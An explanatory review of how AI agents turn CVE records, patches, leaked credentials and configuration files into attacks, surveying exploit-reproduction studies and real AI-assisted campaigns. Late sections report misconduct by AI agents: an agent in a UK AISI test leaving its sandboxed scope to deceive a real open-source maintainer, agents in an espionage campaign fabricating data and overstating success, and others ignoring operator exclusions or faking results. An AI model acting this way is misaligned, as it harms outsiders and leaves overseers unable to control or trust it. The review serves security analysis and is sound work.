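Ullah and colleagues built CVE-GENIE, a team of AI agents that starts from a CVE record and collects the material it links to. The system then installs the vulnerable version of the software, writes an exploit, and writes a separate program to check that the exploit works. They ran it on 841 records from June 2024 to May 2025, all for software with public source code. All of the records appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of the flaws (51%), at an average of $2.77 per record.

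To see which information mattered, the researchers took 15 flaws that the system could reliably reproduce with complete information, then withheld parts of that information. The system reproduced 10 flaws without the patch, 11 without the advisory and its proof of concept, and 9 with only the CVE description and the source code. A difference of one or two flaws is too small to show whether the patch or the advisory matters more. The agents still reproduced most of the flaws without either one because this study gave them the source code.

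These cases were deliberately easy, so the 9 out of 15 result does not apply to flaws in general. The cost may be more informative. For the flaw in the Python library, the system spent $0.67 when it had no advisory. With only the description, it failed once, succeeded on a second try, and spent $4.50 in total. Withholding information made the work slower and several times more expensive, but these prices would not stop many attackers.

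The proof of concept is the part of a notice that people most often hold back, but withholding it seems to offer only limited protection when the code and the patch are public. Among the 25 most common types of flaw, CVE-GENIE reproduced 56% of the flaws with a published proof of concept and 43% of those without. The advantage disappeared in the full set, where about half of the records had no proof of concept and those records accounted for 231 of the 428 successes.

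Chen and colleagues also found that extra information helped little beyond a certain point. They gave 17 models six different amounts of public information about 68 known flaws. The scores rose substantially when the researchers added the entry from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue with more technical detail than a bare CVE record. Advisories and related material from GitHub made little further difference. However, another model graded the answers by comparing them with published exploits, and nobody ran the answers to see whether they worked. The scores therefore show how convincing the answers looked, which is weaker evidence than a test on real software.

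### Why the figures differ

Two other studies got very different results from similar material. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents on 80 known web flaws. The agents had the source code and the description, and had to do everything else, including installing the software. The best combination of agent and model reproduced 22.5% of the flaws in three tries. *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) used 603 of the records from the CVE-GENIE study and reported a 67.8% success rate.

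| Study | Flaws | Who set up the software | What counted as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 15, mixed | Researchers | One working exploit in five tries | 87% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100, web | Researchers | Working proof of concept in all three tries | 72% |
| Shaikh | 603, mixed | Agents, as small test programs | At least some sign that the flaw had been triggered | 67.8% |
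| Ullah and colleagues | 841, mixed | Agents | Exploit that passed an automatic check, in up to three runs | 51% |
| Liu and colleagues | 80, web | Agents | Flaw triggered, in three tries | 22.5% |

**The choice of flaws** affects the success rate because agents reproduce some kinds of flaw much more often than others. CVE-GENIE reproduced 73% of the flaws in libraries, which are components for use in other programs, but 45% of those in web applications and 18% of those in desktop programs. The best agent tested by Liu and colleagues reproduced 63% of the flaws of one type that affects JavaScript libraries, but none of the SQL injection flaws, in which an attacker's input becomes a command to the program's database.

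Researchers also tend to leave out difficult cases. Fang et al. and Zhao et al. used only flaws they could reproduce, which excluded closed-source software and flaws with vague descriptions. Liu et al. left out large projects to keep the experiment manageable. An agent would probably do worse on a random sample of CVE records than on any of these sets.

**The definition of success** explains much of the gap between Shaikh's results and those of Ullah and colleagues, who used many of the same records. Ullah and colleagues' system, CVE-GENIE, had to install the original program. Shaikh's system wrote a small new program around the vulnerable component, designed to make the flaw easy to reach and its effects easy to see. It also counted partial success, on a scale from triggering the flaw to taking over the test program completely. Once the small program was running, the agents triggered the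 flaw in 96.5% of cases. This shows that an agent can usually work out how to trigger a known flaw, but not that it could do so in the full product, where other code may prevent it.

Security teams often decide what to patch first based on a flaw's severity score or a forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit it. Shaikh found that the agents' success rate stayed near 68% regardless of either number, so a low score in a notice did not mean that an agent would find the flaw harder to trigger.

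**Help with set-up** had perhaps the largest effect. Shaikh attributed 110 of CVE-GENIE's failures to set-up problems, 198 to the limits on time and money, and 52 to other technical errors. The limits were low, at $5 and 45 minutes per flaw, and many of the agents that ran out of money were still trying to build the software. The agents never got any version of one project running because its installation instructions were on a separate website that they could not open. Failures like these are weak evidence of how useful the notice was.

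The agents that Liu and colleagues tested had the same trouble. No combination of agent and model installed more than 39% of the programs. Web applications were especially hard when they needed a database and several other services running together. The researchers also barred the agents from using a web browser, a restriction a real attacker would not have.

Set-up problems protect real systems less than these results suggest. An attacker who wants to test an exploit in private has to install the software, as the agents did. But on the target's system, the software is already running with its database connected, so an attacker willing to risk detection can skip the step that caused many of the failures.

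The agents often failed even when the software was running and they had been shown the exact line containing the mistake. In a separate test of this kind, up to 70% of their proofs of concept ran without errors, but no more than 21% triggered the flaw. Logging in was often the obstacle. Liu and colleagues tested agents on 12 SQL injection flaws, using the same descriptions of the flaws each time. Their best agent triggered 8 when given a token that proved it had already logged in, 6 when it had to log in by itself, and only 1 when it had no login information. In the invoice case, someone who has read both the advisory and the patch still needs a customer's account to open any invoice.

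## What do documentation, configuration files and exposed credentials add?

Unlike the code and the advisory, other public material sometimes gives an attacker a customer's account or shows which firms run an unpatched version. Documentation describes how a system should behave, a configuration file records how one copy is set up, and a working credential can let someone in even if the software has no flaw. The evidence on these three is very uneven. Researchers have counted hundreds of thousands of working credentials, but nobody seems to have measured how much documentation helps an AI agent.

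### General and deployment-specific information

Source code, patches, advisories and manuals are general information, which is the same for every firm that uses the program. Deployment-specific information describes one installed copy. For example, a firm's configuration file might show that the page for old invoices is turned on, that the firm still runs version 3.1, and where its database is.

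General information about a flaw puts every user of the program at risk until they install the patch. Information about a specific deployment usually endangers only one organisation, but it helps an attacker more because it includes details that the attacker can't learn by studying a private copy of the program. For example, an agent normally has to contact a firm's server to find out which version the firm runs, and someone may notice. If the firm has published its configuration by mistake, the agent can read it without contacting the server.

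A sample configuration file that comes with a program contains general information about that program, while a copy that a firm fills in and uploads by accident contains details specific to that firm. But if the sample includes a default password, it also reveals the password of any firm that never changed it.

### Manuals

A manual would probably help an agent mainly by showing what the program's developers intended. For example, a sentence in the invoicing program's manual stating that customers can see only their own invoices would confirm that the missing check is a mistake. Manuals also describe the accounts that exist after installation and the protections that should surround a program. They explain how to get a copy running, which is where the agents in the CVE-GENIE tests often failed.

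These are reasons to expect some benefit, but they don't show how large it is. A proper test would give the same agent the same programs with and without their manuals, much as Zhao and colleagues did with patches. No such comparison seems to exist. The closest study is *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), which sampled 17,022 skills (add-on packages that give an AI agent new abilities) from a public marketplace. It compared what the developers intended with what the skills did when they ran, which is the kind of comparison a manual makes possible. But it measured how skills leak credentials, not how much a description of the intended behaviour helps someone find flaws.

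There is also little research on the wider subject. For *A study of cybersecurity literature on open source software and AI*, commissioned by the British government department DCMS, the University of Greenwich screened 14,561 academic records and found 43 that met its criteria. Strict criteria may partly explain the small number.

Hiding the manual for a well-known program would probably achieve little, since it is likely to be in a language model's training data. A manual for an organisation's internal system could add more, because the model has no other source of information about what the system is for.

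### Configuration files

Configuration files often become public because they are stored with the code and contain whatever the program needs to run. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2025-07-23* (2025) describes a typical accident, in which someone uploaded a deployment plan, a file that lists the changes a tool is about to make to live systems. The file was not readable as text, but anyone could unpack it and find a GitHub access token and other credentials. A person noticed the exposure about half an hour later. The team found more credentials over the following 40 minutes, including one for a database, and finished the repairs the next day.

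A much worse case came to light in May 2026. A contractor for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect other government agencies from hackers, had kept a public repository since the previous November. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, it contained working cloud keys and plaintext passwords beside files on how the agency builds, tests and deploys its software. The combination is more dangerous than either part because an attacker could use the files to choose targets and the keys to reach them. Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant who examined the repository, pointed to the agency's internal store of software components, where an intruder could have hidden a back door that the agency would then install with every new program it built. CISA said it had no indication that anyone had compromised sensitive data.

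Organisations can replace leaked passwords more easily than they can redesign a network. In *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live*, an article for the security company Truffle Security, Ayrey describes the repository as a detailed map of the agency's cloud systems, including their accounts, network layout and security products. Such a map may well stay useful for years after the last leaked password has stopped working, though Ayrey's claim that it does not expire seems a little too strong, since networks change and an old map gradually becomes wrong.

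An agent could read hundreds of such files in minutes and pick out the parts useful for an attack. Nobody has measured how much time this saves an attacker, or how often an attack succeeds only because of it.

### Half a million working credentials

Exposed credentials have been measured better than documentation or configuration files. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports a scan of The Stack v3, a snapshot of 224 million public GitHub repositories assembled for training language models. The snapshot closed in August 2025 and contains about 58 billion files. In late July 2026, the company tried each suspected credential on the service that issued it, and 543,699 still worked.

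That last step makes the figure stronger than most. GitGuardian, another company that looks for leaked credentials, counted 23.8 million secrets in the public code that developers uploaded to GitHub in 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that this total depends on what the company's detectors recognise and how it handles duplicates, and that a detected credential may not work.

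Half of the working credentials in Truffle Security's scan had been public for at least 784 days. A tenth had been public for more than six years, and the oldest dated from 2009. These ages cover only credentials that still worked, so they don't show how long a typical leak lasts. The snapshot was almost a year old at the time of the tests, so every credential in it had been public for at least that long, and the count excludes any that their owners had already replaced.

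A shorter study by the same company is closer to the typical case. It followed 10,000 leaked credentials for 31 days, and Ayrey reports that 74% still worked at the end. Owners who acted nearly always did so within three days. More than half the time, developers who deleted the file containing a credential never replaced the credential itself. The credential may also stay visible after the original is deleted, because other people have often copied the repository. Chen and Zhang found that credentials removed from 107 original repositories were still present in more than 50 independent copies.

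Public code probably contains more than 543,699 working credentials, because the snapshot holds only the main version of each repository on one day. It leaves out the history of earlier changes, where deleted passwords often remain. *28,000 Exposed Git Repositories Leak Credentials* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a separate discovery of repositories with active credentials for cloud, payment and AI services.

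However, some working credentials give access to very little, and a few are public on purpose. The scan found 33,343 working Google keys of a type that developers use for many services. A key for showing a Google map has to appear in the web page that contains the map, so some of the 33,343 may not be leaks. It is also unknown how many of the credentials attackers have found or used. Truffle Security sells a credential scanner and benefits when the problem looks large, but it tested each credential, which leaves less room for exaggeration than counting suspicious strings would.

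### What GitHub's blocking stopped

GitHub tries to stop these leaks with push protection, which checks each upload to a public repository and blocks it if it contains a credential that the software recognises. GitHub made this the default in February 2024. Its announcement, *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024), says the company had detected more than a million leaked secrets in public repositories in the first eight weeks of that year. Users can still override a block or, as the CISA contractor did, switch the feature off.

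Truffle Security sorted the working credentials by the protection that GitHub offered when each one leaked:

| When the credential leaked | GitHub's protection for public code | Still working in July 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2023 | No free alerts for every repository | 245,959 | 45.2% |
| February 2023 to February 2024 | Free alerts, with blocking as an option from May 2023 | 97,897 | 18.0% |
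| February 2024 to August 2025 | Blocking by default | 199,843 | 36.8% |

Truffle Security estimates that blocking roughly halves the rate at which the credentials it recognises reach public code. The number in the last row still doubled after blocking became the default, but that period is about six months longer than the one before, developers now publish far more code, and owners have had less time to replace the newest credentials.

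The larger problem is that, by default, GitHub does not block the kinds of credentials that make up 51.8% of the working ones in the scan. These include private keys and database connection strings, which combine a database's address and its password in one line. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* explains that the software blocks only the most recent versions of a service's tokens, since older formats are more likely to cause false alarms. Many developers would presumably turn off a tool that kept stopping harmless uploads.

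Better patterns can't entirely solve this. A Google key for a public map may have exactly the same format as a key for Google's Gemini models, whose use can be billed to the key's owner, and only the surrounding code shows which one it is.

Blocking also does nothing about credentials that are already public. GitHub forwards many of these to the companies that issued them but does not require the companies to cancel them. There were 3.72 working credentials per million files among files last changed in 2014, compared with 11.62 among those last changed in 2025. Part of that difference is expected, because owners have had eleven more years to cancel the older credentials.

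The scan can't show the effect of GitHub's latest changes because its snapshot closed eight months before GitHub announced them. GitHub's *Secret scanning pattern updates and product improvements* (2026) said in April that the default block would cover more services, including Cloudflare and Figma, and would apply to more of the copies that developers make of company repositories.

### What an agent adds to pattern matching

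Most searches for exposed credentials don't need an AI agent. Many credentials have a well-known format, such as a fixed length or the same few opening characters, so a conventional scanner can find them among billions of files and a short program can check whether they work. Attackers could do this long before language models could do it well.

AI could help more with finding credentials that have no standard format. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) notes that pattern-based tools detect established formats, which passwords made up by people don't have. GitHub likewise uses patterns to find keys for particular services, and AI models to find passwords and other unstructured secrets.

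*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use surrounding code to tell real secrets from false matches. The dataset held 97,479 possible secrets that 761 search patterns had found in 818 public repositories. People had checked them all and found that only 15,084 (15%) were real, while the rest included dummy passwords and placeholders. The researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-4o a sample of the strings, each with 200 characters of surrounding code. After seeing a few examples, the model caught 95% of the real secrets, and 93% of the strings it marked as secret were real.

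That second figure is inflated because half of the strings in the test were real secrets. With the original share of 15%, the same error rates would make only about 72% of the model's positive answers correct, which is still much better than the patterns alone. A much smaller open-weight model outperformed GPT-4o after the researchers trained it for the task, so an attacker would not need access to a leading company's model.

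GPT-4o was weaker at telling types of secret apart. It identified private keys almost perfectly, but only 8% of the strings it labelled as "generic" secrets belonged in that group. After training, another small model sorted the secrets by type with 98% accuracy. An attacker who knows that a string is a private key still has to find out what it unlocks.

In the CISA repository, for example, one private key gave administrator rights over the agency's code on GitHub, but according to Ayrey, standard scanners gave it the same label as every other private key there. Researchers recognized its importance only when they combined it with a detail from a separate file. The agency cancelled the key within a day of their test, three days after the first news report.

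An agent that reads whole projects should be good at making such connections, since agents already trace flaws through several files. But people made the connection here, and Truffle Security said its ordinary scanner would soon do so automatically. Conventional software can also match some credentials to the systems they open. *AssetHarvester* (2024) describes a tool that does this for four types of database without a language model. When tested on 1,791 known pairs of credentials and databases from 188 public repositories, the tool found 90% of the pairs, and 97% of its matches were correct.

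So an agent's advantage may be that it can handle more types of system. Someone has to write rules for each type of database or service before a conventional tool can make the match, whereas an agent could try to work out an unfamiliar system from the code and the manual. This is plausible, but the studies don't test it. Rahman and colleagues used models from 2024 and showed them at most 200 characters on either side of a string, which would rarely include a detail from another file. A direct test would give a scanner and a current agent the same repositories and count how often each correctly identifies what a credential opens.

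### British public-sector code

In the most prominent AI search of this kind, the security consultancy ControlPlane examined 349 public codebases from 33 British public-sector organisations. *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) reports that ControlPlane researcher Chris Nesbitt-Smith used Anthropic's Claude Opus and Sonnet models and found problems in two-thirds of the codebases. *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) puts the number of serious flaws at more than 100.

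One finding was a Microsoft login credential that the Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals in England, had left in public code for 18 months. ControlPlane says, in an account Kobie quotes, that a single request confirmed the credential was active. It gave access to all of the Inspectorate's sites on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing documents. Anyone who found it could have used it without exploiting a software flaw or knowing much about security. *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* warns departments against leaving credentials in public code.

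The case shows how much damage one line of text could have done, but it is less useful as evidence about AI, because scanners already have patterns for many Microsoft credentials and an ordinary tool might have found this one too. The two-thirds figure is also inconclusive, because it covers many kinds of problem and counts a codebase with one minor mistake the same as one with a working password.

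ControlPlane sells security services, so it benefits from reports of flaws in other people's code. The government's own results make the general picture more credible, because departments had little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of their own systems. *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which officials used leading AI models to scan the government's public repositories. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reports 407 findings across nine departments, including login bypasses and flaws that allow remote code execution. Neither ControlPlane's search nor the government's compared AI with a conventional scanner on the same code.

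### Do component lists guide attackers?

People have argued about software component lists, often called SBOMs, since well before AI agents could use them. Critics say the lists guide attackers to a product's weak points. If the invoicing program's list includes an outdated component for reading PDF files, an attacker can look up its known flaws without examining the program. Agents strengthen this objection because they can compare thousands of lists with each day's new CVE records, and can often turn a record into a working exploit for a few dollars.

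The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency that coordinated much of the early work on these lists, answered the objection in its *SBOM Myths vs. Facts* in 2021. It accepted that attackers can use the lists, but argued that attackers don't need them and that defenders gain far more from them. An attacker can try an exploit on every machine within reach and see where it works. In December 2021, when a critical flaw became public in Log4j, a component inside thousands of products, attackers tried to exploit it all over the internet, while many organisations spent weeks finding out which of their systems contained Log4j. Defenders can't rely on guessing, because one overlooked copy is enough to let an intruder in.

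Agents also strengthen this reply, because they are increasingly able to identify the components of a finished program by analysing it, so keeping the list secret hinders attackers less. A customer could in principle do the same analysis, but would have to repeat it for every product and every update, and some licences forbid it. A list also shows only that a component is present, not whether an attacker can reach the faulty part.

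No published experiment seems to have tested either side of this dispute, for example by giving agents the same targets with and without a component list. Which side is right probably depends on the list. A list for open-source software adds very little, because the repository usually names the dependencies already. A list for a closed product could save an attacker some analysis, but the maker can give it to customers without posting it online. The objection to publishing is strongest for an organisation's inventory of its own live systems. If the inventory includes version numbers, it shows which machines still lack a patch, and hardly anyone outside the organisation has a reason to see it.

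## Have AI agents chosen targets and planned real attacks this way?

AI agents have planned large parts of real attacks. In one campaign in August 2026, they worked from an advisory, a patch and a list of machines running the software. But in almost every documented case, a person decided whom to attack, or at least what kind of victim to look for. The main exception is a British government test in July 2026, in which an agent picked a real target that nobody had given it.

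### What planning adds

Suppose an attacker has an exploit that works on a private copy of the invoicing program. To profit from it, they need to know which firms still run version 3.1 of the program. They also have to decide which firms are worth attacking and in what order, perhaps a wholesaler with 10,000 customers before a florist with 40. The order matters because more firms install the patch every day, and the first victim to notice may warn the others.

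These decisions need less expertise than writing an exploit, but they take time, and each new target requires more of them. Conventional scripts have long done part of this work, such as checking thousands of addresses for a version number. They often fail in situations their author didn't foresee, such as an unusual installation, whereas an agent can read the error message and try something else.

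Attackers also differ in what they start with. A spy usually starts with an organisation and looks for any way in. A criminal who wants money can start with a flaw and look for anyone whose software has it, or start with a leaked password and attack whoever owns it. Advisories and patches are most useful to attackers who start with a flaw.

### Starting with a victim

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case, an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group first chose roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, then used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, against them. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

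People picked the targets. After an operator entered one, the agents examined its systems, looked for flaws and wrote exploits, often for several organisations at once. They then waited for a person to approve the attack. People also approved the use of stolen passwords on sensitive systems and made the final decision about which data to take. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

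Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, but people still controlled the operation. They chose the victims and could have stopped it at each approval. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace and volume of requests, which reached several per second, but did not explain how it turned them into a percentage.

The agents did more of the planning once inside a victim's network. They mapped the systems, identified valuable databases, worked out which systems each stolen password opened, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators chose which organisations to attack but let the agents decide much of what to target inside them.

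The agents often overstated their success. They reported passwords that did not work, sometimes made up data, and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The problem is probably harder to solve in a real attack than in tests on a private copy, because a failed login on a live network may set off an alarm.

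The case is weaker evidence about how agents use public software information, because the agents mainly studied the targets' live systems and the operators relied on ordinary open-source security tools. Anthropic says the agents researched ways to exploit a flaw they had found, but it does not describe them working from a project's source code or a new patch.

A year later, people still chose most of the victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a Russian espionage group used AI to collect information from public sources and build lists of people to deceive with fake emails. A person chose each target, mostly Ukrainian and other European governments, diplomats and defence companies. In another, a lone French-speaking activist tracked 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into the systems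 of at least 14.

A Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, gave its agents more freedom. The operators chose the industries to look at. The agents then searched for systems exposed to the internet, compared them with known flaws, and used the results of each round to add targets for the next. The operators did hands-on work only against victims inside China, so many of the foreign organisations on the target list may only have been scanned.

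### Starting with a flaw

PaperCut makes software that organisations use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 it issued emergency patches for flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to the security news site SC Media. Four days later someone, probably a Russian speaker, downloaded the advisory and the software versions from before and after the patch. GreyNoise, which runs sensors that attract and record attacks, reconstructed what happened next.

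| Time since the download | Event |
|---|---|
| 34 minutes | First list of systems that might be vulnerable |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | Comparison of the two versions and work on exploits |
| 1 hour 20 minutes | Request to the operator for permission to continue |
| 1 hour 41 minutes | 1,005 possible targets sorted by country |
| 3 hours 55 minutes | First break-in, in Australia |
| 4 hours 30 minutes | Operator's list of 28 countries to avoid applied to the targets |
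| 6 hours 15 minutes | Full control of the first victim's network |
| 17 hours 45 minutes | Start of the mass campaign |

The first target list was ready before the exploit was. Planning could now happen alongside the technical work, without a person having to finish one job before starting the next.

The operator chose which software to attack and which countries to leave alone. Hundreds of agents, using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, broke into at least 440 systems belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. At the start of the mass campaign, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The agent system also automatically found and fixed a bug in the attack software.

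This case is the closest real parallel to the experiments with notices and patches. The attacker learned what was wrong with the software from the advisory and the patch. An internet scanning service, which records what is running on publicly reachable machines, helped the attacker find who was using the software, so no victim needed to have leaked anything.

The campaign was much less successful after the first step. The attacker stole credentials from 280 of the 440 systems but gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. GreyNoise points out that the attacker did not follow up every break-in immediately, which partly explains the low number. In at least one case, a commercial firewall stopped the attack.

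The agents also attacked systems in countries that the operator had told them to avoid. GreyNoise's victim table includes 20 systems in eight of the 28 excluded countries, including nine in South Africa, five in Brazil and one in China. GreyNoise does not know why, but errors in the free database that the attacker used to match addresses to countries may explain some of these cases. Either way, the operator did not fully control who became a victim.

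Almost half of the compromised systems (204) were in education. GreyNoise thinks this has more to do with who buys PaperCut than with any interest in schools. When an attack starts with a flaw in a piece of software, the victims depend largely on who uses that software.

Google found a more automated system, which did not need a person to choose the flaw either. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a set of agents that continuously compared the code of widely used software before and after each patch. When a fix appeared, the system inferred what had been wrong, drafted an exploit and ran it. Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company's team for tracking hackers, calls the system exploit_agent in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the November edition of its quarterly report. Google says it had not previously seen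 attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws with no person involved.

The human operator's interests still seem to have influenced who the victims were. The patches determined which flaws the system could use, but data on the attacker's server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, which is too narrow a group to result from patches alone.

Otto's account gives no number of successful break-ins. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes a comment in the system's settings that describes it as a "pilot". Google also found that agent tools of this kind favour speed over stealth and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Other attackers' results suggest that many automatic exploits fail. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared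 within days, and most did not work.

### Starting with a password

In some of Anthropic's 2026 cases, attackers chose their victims based on leaked credentials they had found. Anthropic investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, ran an ordinary credential scanner over them, and separately collected GitHub access tokens. The operator used credentials from these two sources to get in for most of its confirmed break-ins. Any company with a working credential in the results was a potential victim, so the operator did not need to pick a company first.

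The attackers did not need an AI agent for the search itself. Agents became useful once the attackers had a password and faced an unfamiliar system. In one break-in, a single stolen developer token led to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic says that operators often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI.

When the same criminals wanted to attack a particular company, they appear to have collected bug-bounty submissions, which are reports that researchers send to companies for a reward. These reports can show what kinds of mistakes a company tends to make, as a project's old fixes can.

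Google's September 2026 quarterly report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, describes a similar division of work. A criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them as a base. According to the technology news site ITPro, the attacker then needed only an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions. In less than six hours, the agents planned, built and ran a campaign that collected thousands of credentials belonging to others. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) adds that the agents dealt with technical problems without the attacker's help.

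The person provided the first break-in, the goal and the written playbooks, so it is unclear how much planning was left to the agents. The agents found the credentials through automated scanning. The case is therefore better evidence of how fast agents can carry out a plan than of how well they can make one from published code or notices.

### Does it matter that people still choose?

Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that attackers had kept the decisions that mattered most to them, including choosing targets, working out how to make money from the results, and doing the final review. This might limit the danger, since the number of attackers would still limit the number of attacks.

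But choosing a target was already quick. A person can name an industry, a country or a program in a few seconds, and in the PaperCut case one such decision led to 440 compromised systems. Anthropic argues that agents lower the cost of each attack while the possible reward stays about the same, so it becomes worth attacking organisations that attackers used to ignore.

Human approval matters more when agents make mistakes. In the 2025 espionage campaign, operators had to check the agent's claims, which were often false. An attacker who skips this step risks wasting effort or alerting the victim. The espionage groups may have kept closer control partly because a spy who wants one ministry has more to lose from each failure than an attacker who tries hundreds of systems at once.

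Several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's 2026 report occurred in operations where a person directed every step, so more AI autonomy doesn't always mean more damage.

### When an agent picked its own target

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes a hacking exercise it gave agents in July 2026. The exercise covered seven models and 122 runs, and was meant to target only simulated networks. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had turned off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

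In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to solve the exercise by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and tried to deceive one of them into accepting the code. AISI had not asked it to attack the project or deceive anyone.

The agent used public information about people as well as software. Open-source projects usually show who approves changes and how those people discuss proposals, because contributors need to know whom to ask and what a good proposal looks like. An attacker can use the same information to decide whom to approach.

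The attempt failed because the maintainer refused the code. Another person suspected that the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the agents nearly succeeded and the outcome depended on people being vigilant. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

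AISI names several causes. The agents kept looking for new routes when the intended one was difficult. Mistakes in the set-up led some to believe they could not solve the exercise within its limits, although others misbehaved even with the right instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well. No one was monitoring the runs as they happened.

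Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These numbers don't give a general rate of misbehaviour, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and the public cannot use either model in the form that AISI tested.

It is also unclear whether the agent understood what it was doing. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet the agent seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. If so, the incident is weaker evidence that an agent would knowingly harm strangers, but it is still good evidence that an agent can get from a general goal to a specific project and person without human direction.

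Other agents have attacked outsiders during tests. Otto mentions that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, though it did not appear to be aiming at specific targets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Those categories are broad, so the total does not show how often agents choose targets.

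### How investigators know an agent was involved

Outside observers can rarely tell whether AI carried out an attack. Google notes that the methods are the same as before, mainly stolen credentials and unpatched systems. High speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because an ordinary script can break into 11 organisations in 26 seconds once someone has written a working exploit. Google acknowledges, in a passage Gizmodo quotes, that attackers have long used scripts to automate their work.

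The best evidence comes from the agents' own records or the attacker's machines. Even then, some of the most interesting conclusions are still inferences.

| Case | Direct evidence of agent activity | What investigators inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic's records of how the group used Claude | AI's 80–90% share of the work, and the link to the Chinese state |
| Credential theft in six hours | Google's investigation of the break-in | How much of the plan came from the agents |
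| PaperCut | Activity on the attacker's machines, seen by GreyNoise, and files recovered by another firm | The operator's language, and why the agents ignored the exclusions |
| exploit_agent | Software, settings and stolen data on an exposed server | The operator's language and interest in French websites |
| AISI test | Transcripts of the runs | Whether the agent knew that its targets were real |

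The software on the server shows that exploit_agent could go from a patch to an attack by itself, and the stolen data shows that its operator had victims. It is harder to tell from the server whether a person stepped in during a given break-in. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee says the attacker automated the whole process of gaining unauthorised access to organisations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, says only that the system was set up to reach an "attempted break-in" without a person steering each step. Costello's weaker claim is enough to show that attackers have automated the use of public patches.

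Some widely reported claims rest on weaker evidence. In May 2026 Google announced that a criminal group had planned to use an unknown flaw in a mass attack. Google "believes" AI helped to develop the exploit, according to Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*. Google may well be right, but this is a judgement about the code's origin, not a record of an agent writing it. Google's view that the many broken PHP exploits are likely to be AI-generated is also a judgement of this kind.

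Monthly totals of exploited flaws are even weaker evidence of AI use. Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The count doesn't show how anyone found the flaws, so the increase could come from attackers using AI, from investigators getting better at noticing attacks, or from both.

### What investigators can't see

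Each organisation sees only part of the problem. Anthropic can read what people ask Claude to do, but not what they ask other companies' models to do. The PaperCut attacker used a DeepSeek model, and exploit_agent could use models running on the attacker's own hardware, where no developer can monitor them. Google's investigators often see the damage first and have to infer which tools the attacker used.

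In 2025 Anthropic suggested that attackers were probably using other advanced models in similar ways, although it had evidence only about its own models. The PaperCut campaign and exploit_agent have since supported that guess.

The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Google learned about exploit_agent because its operator had left a server exposed, and some of the PaperCut evidence came from an exposed directory. More careful attackers are less likely to appear in such reports. Anthropic says that it chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and new, and that they "aren't typical misuse". The reports establish that attackers use agents in these ways, but they can't show what share of attacks involves an agent.

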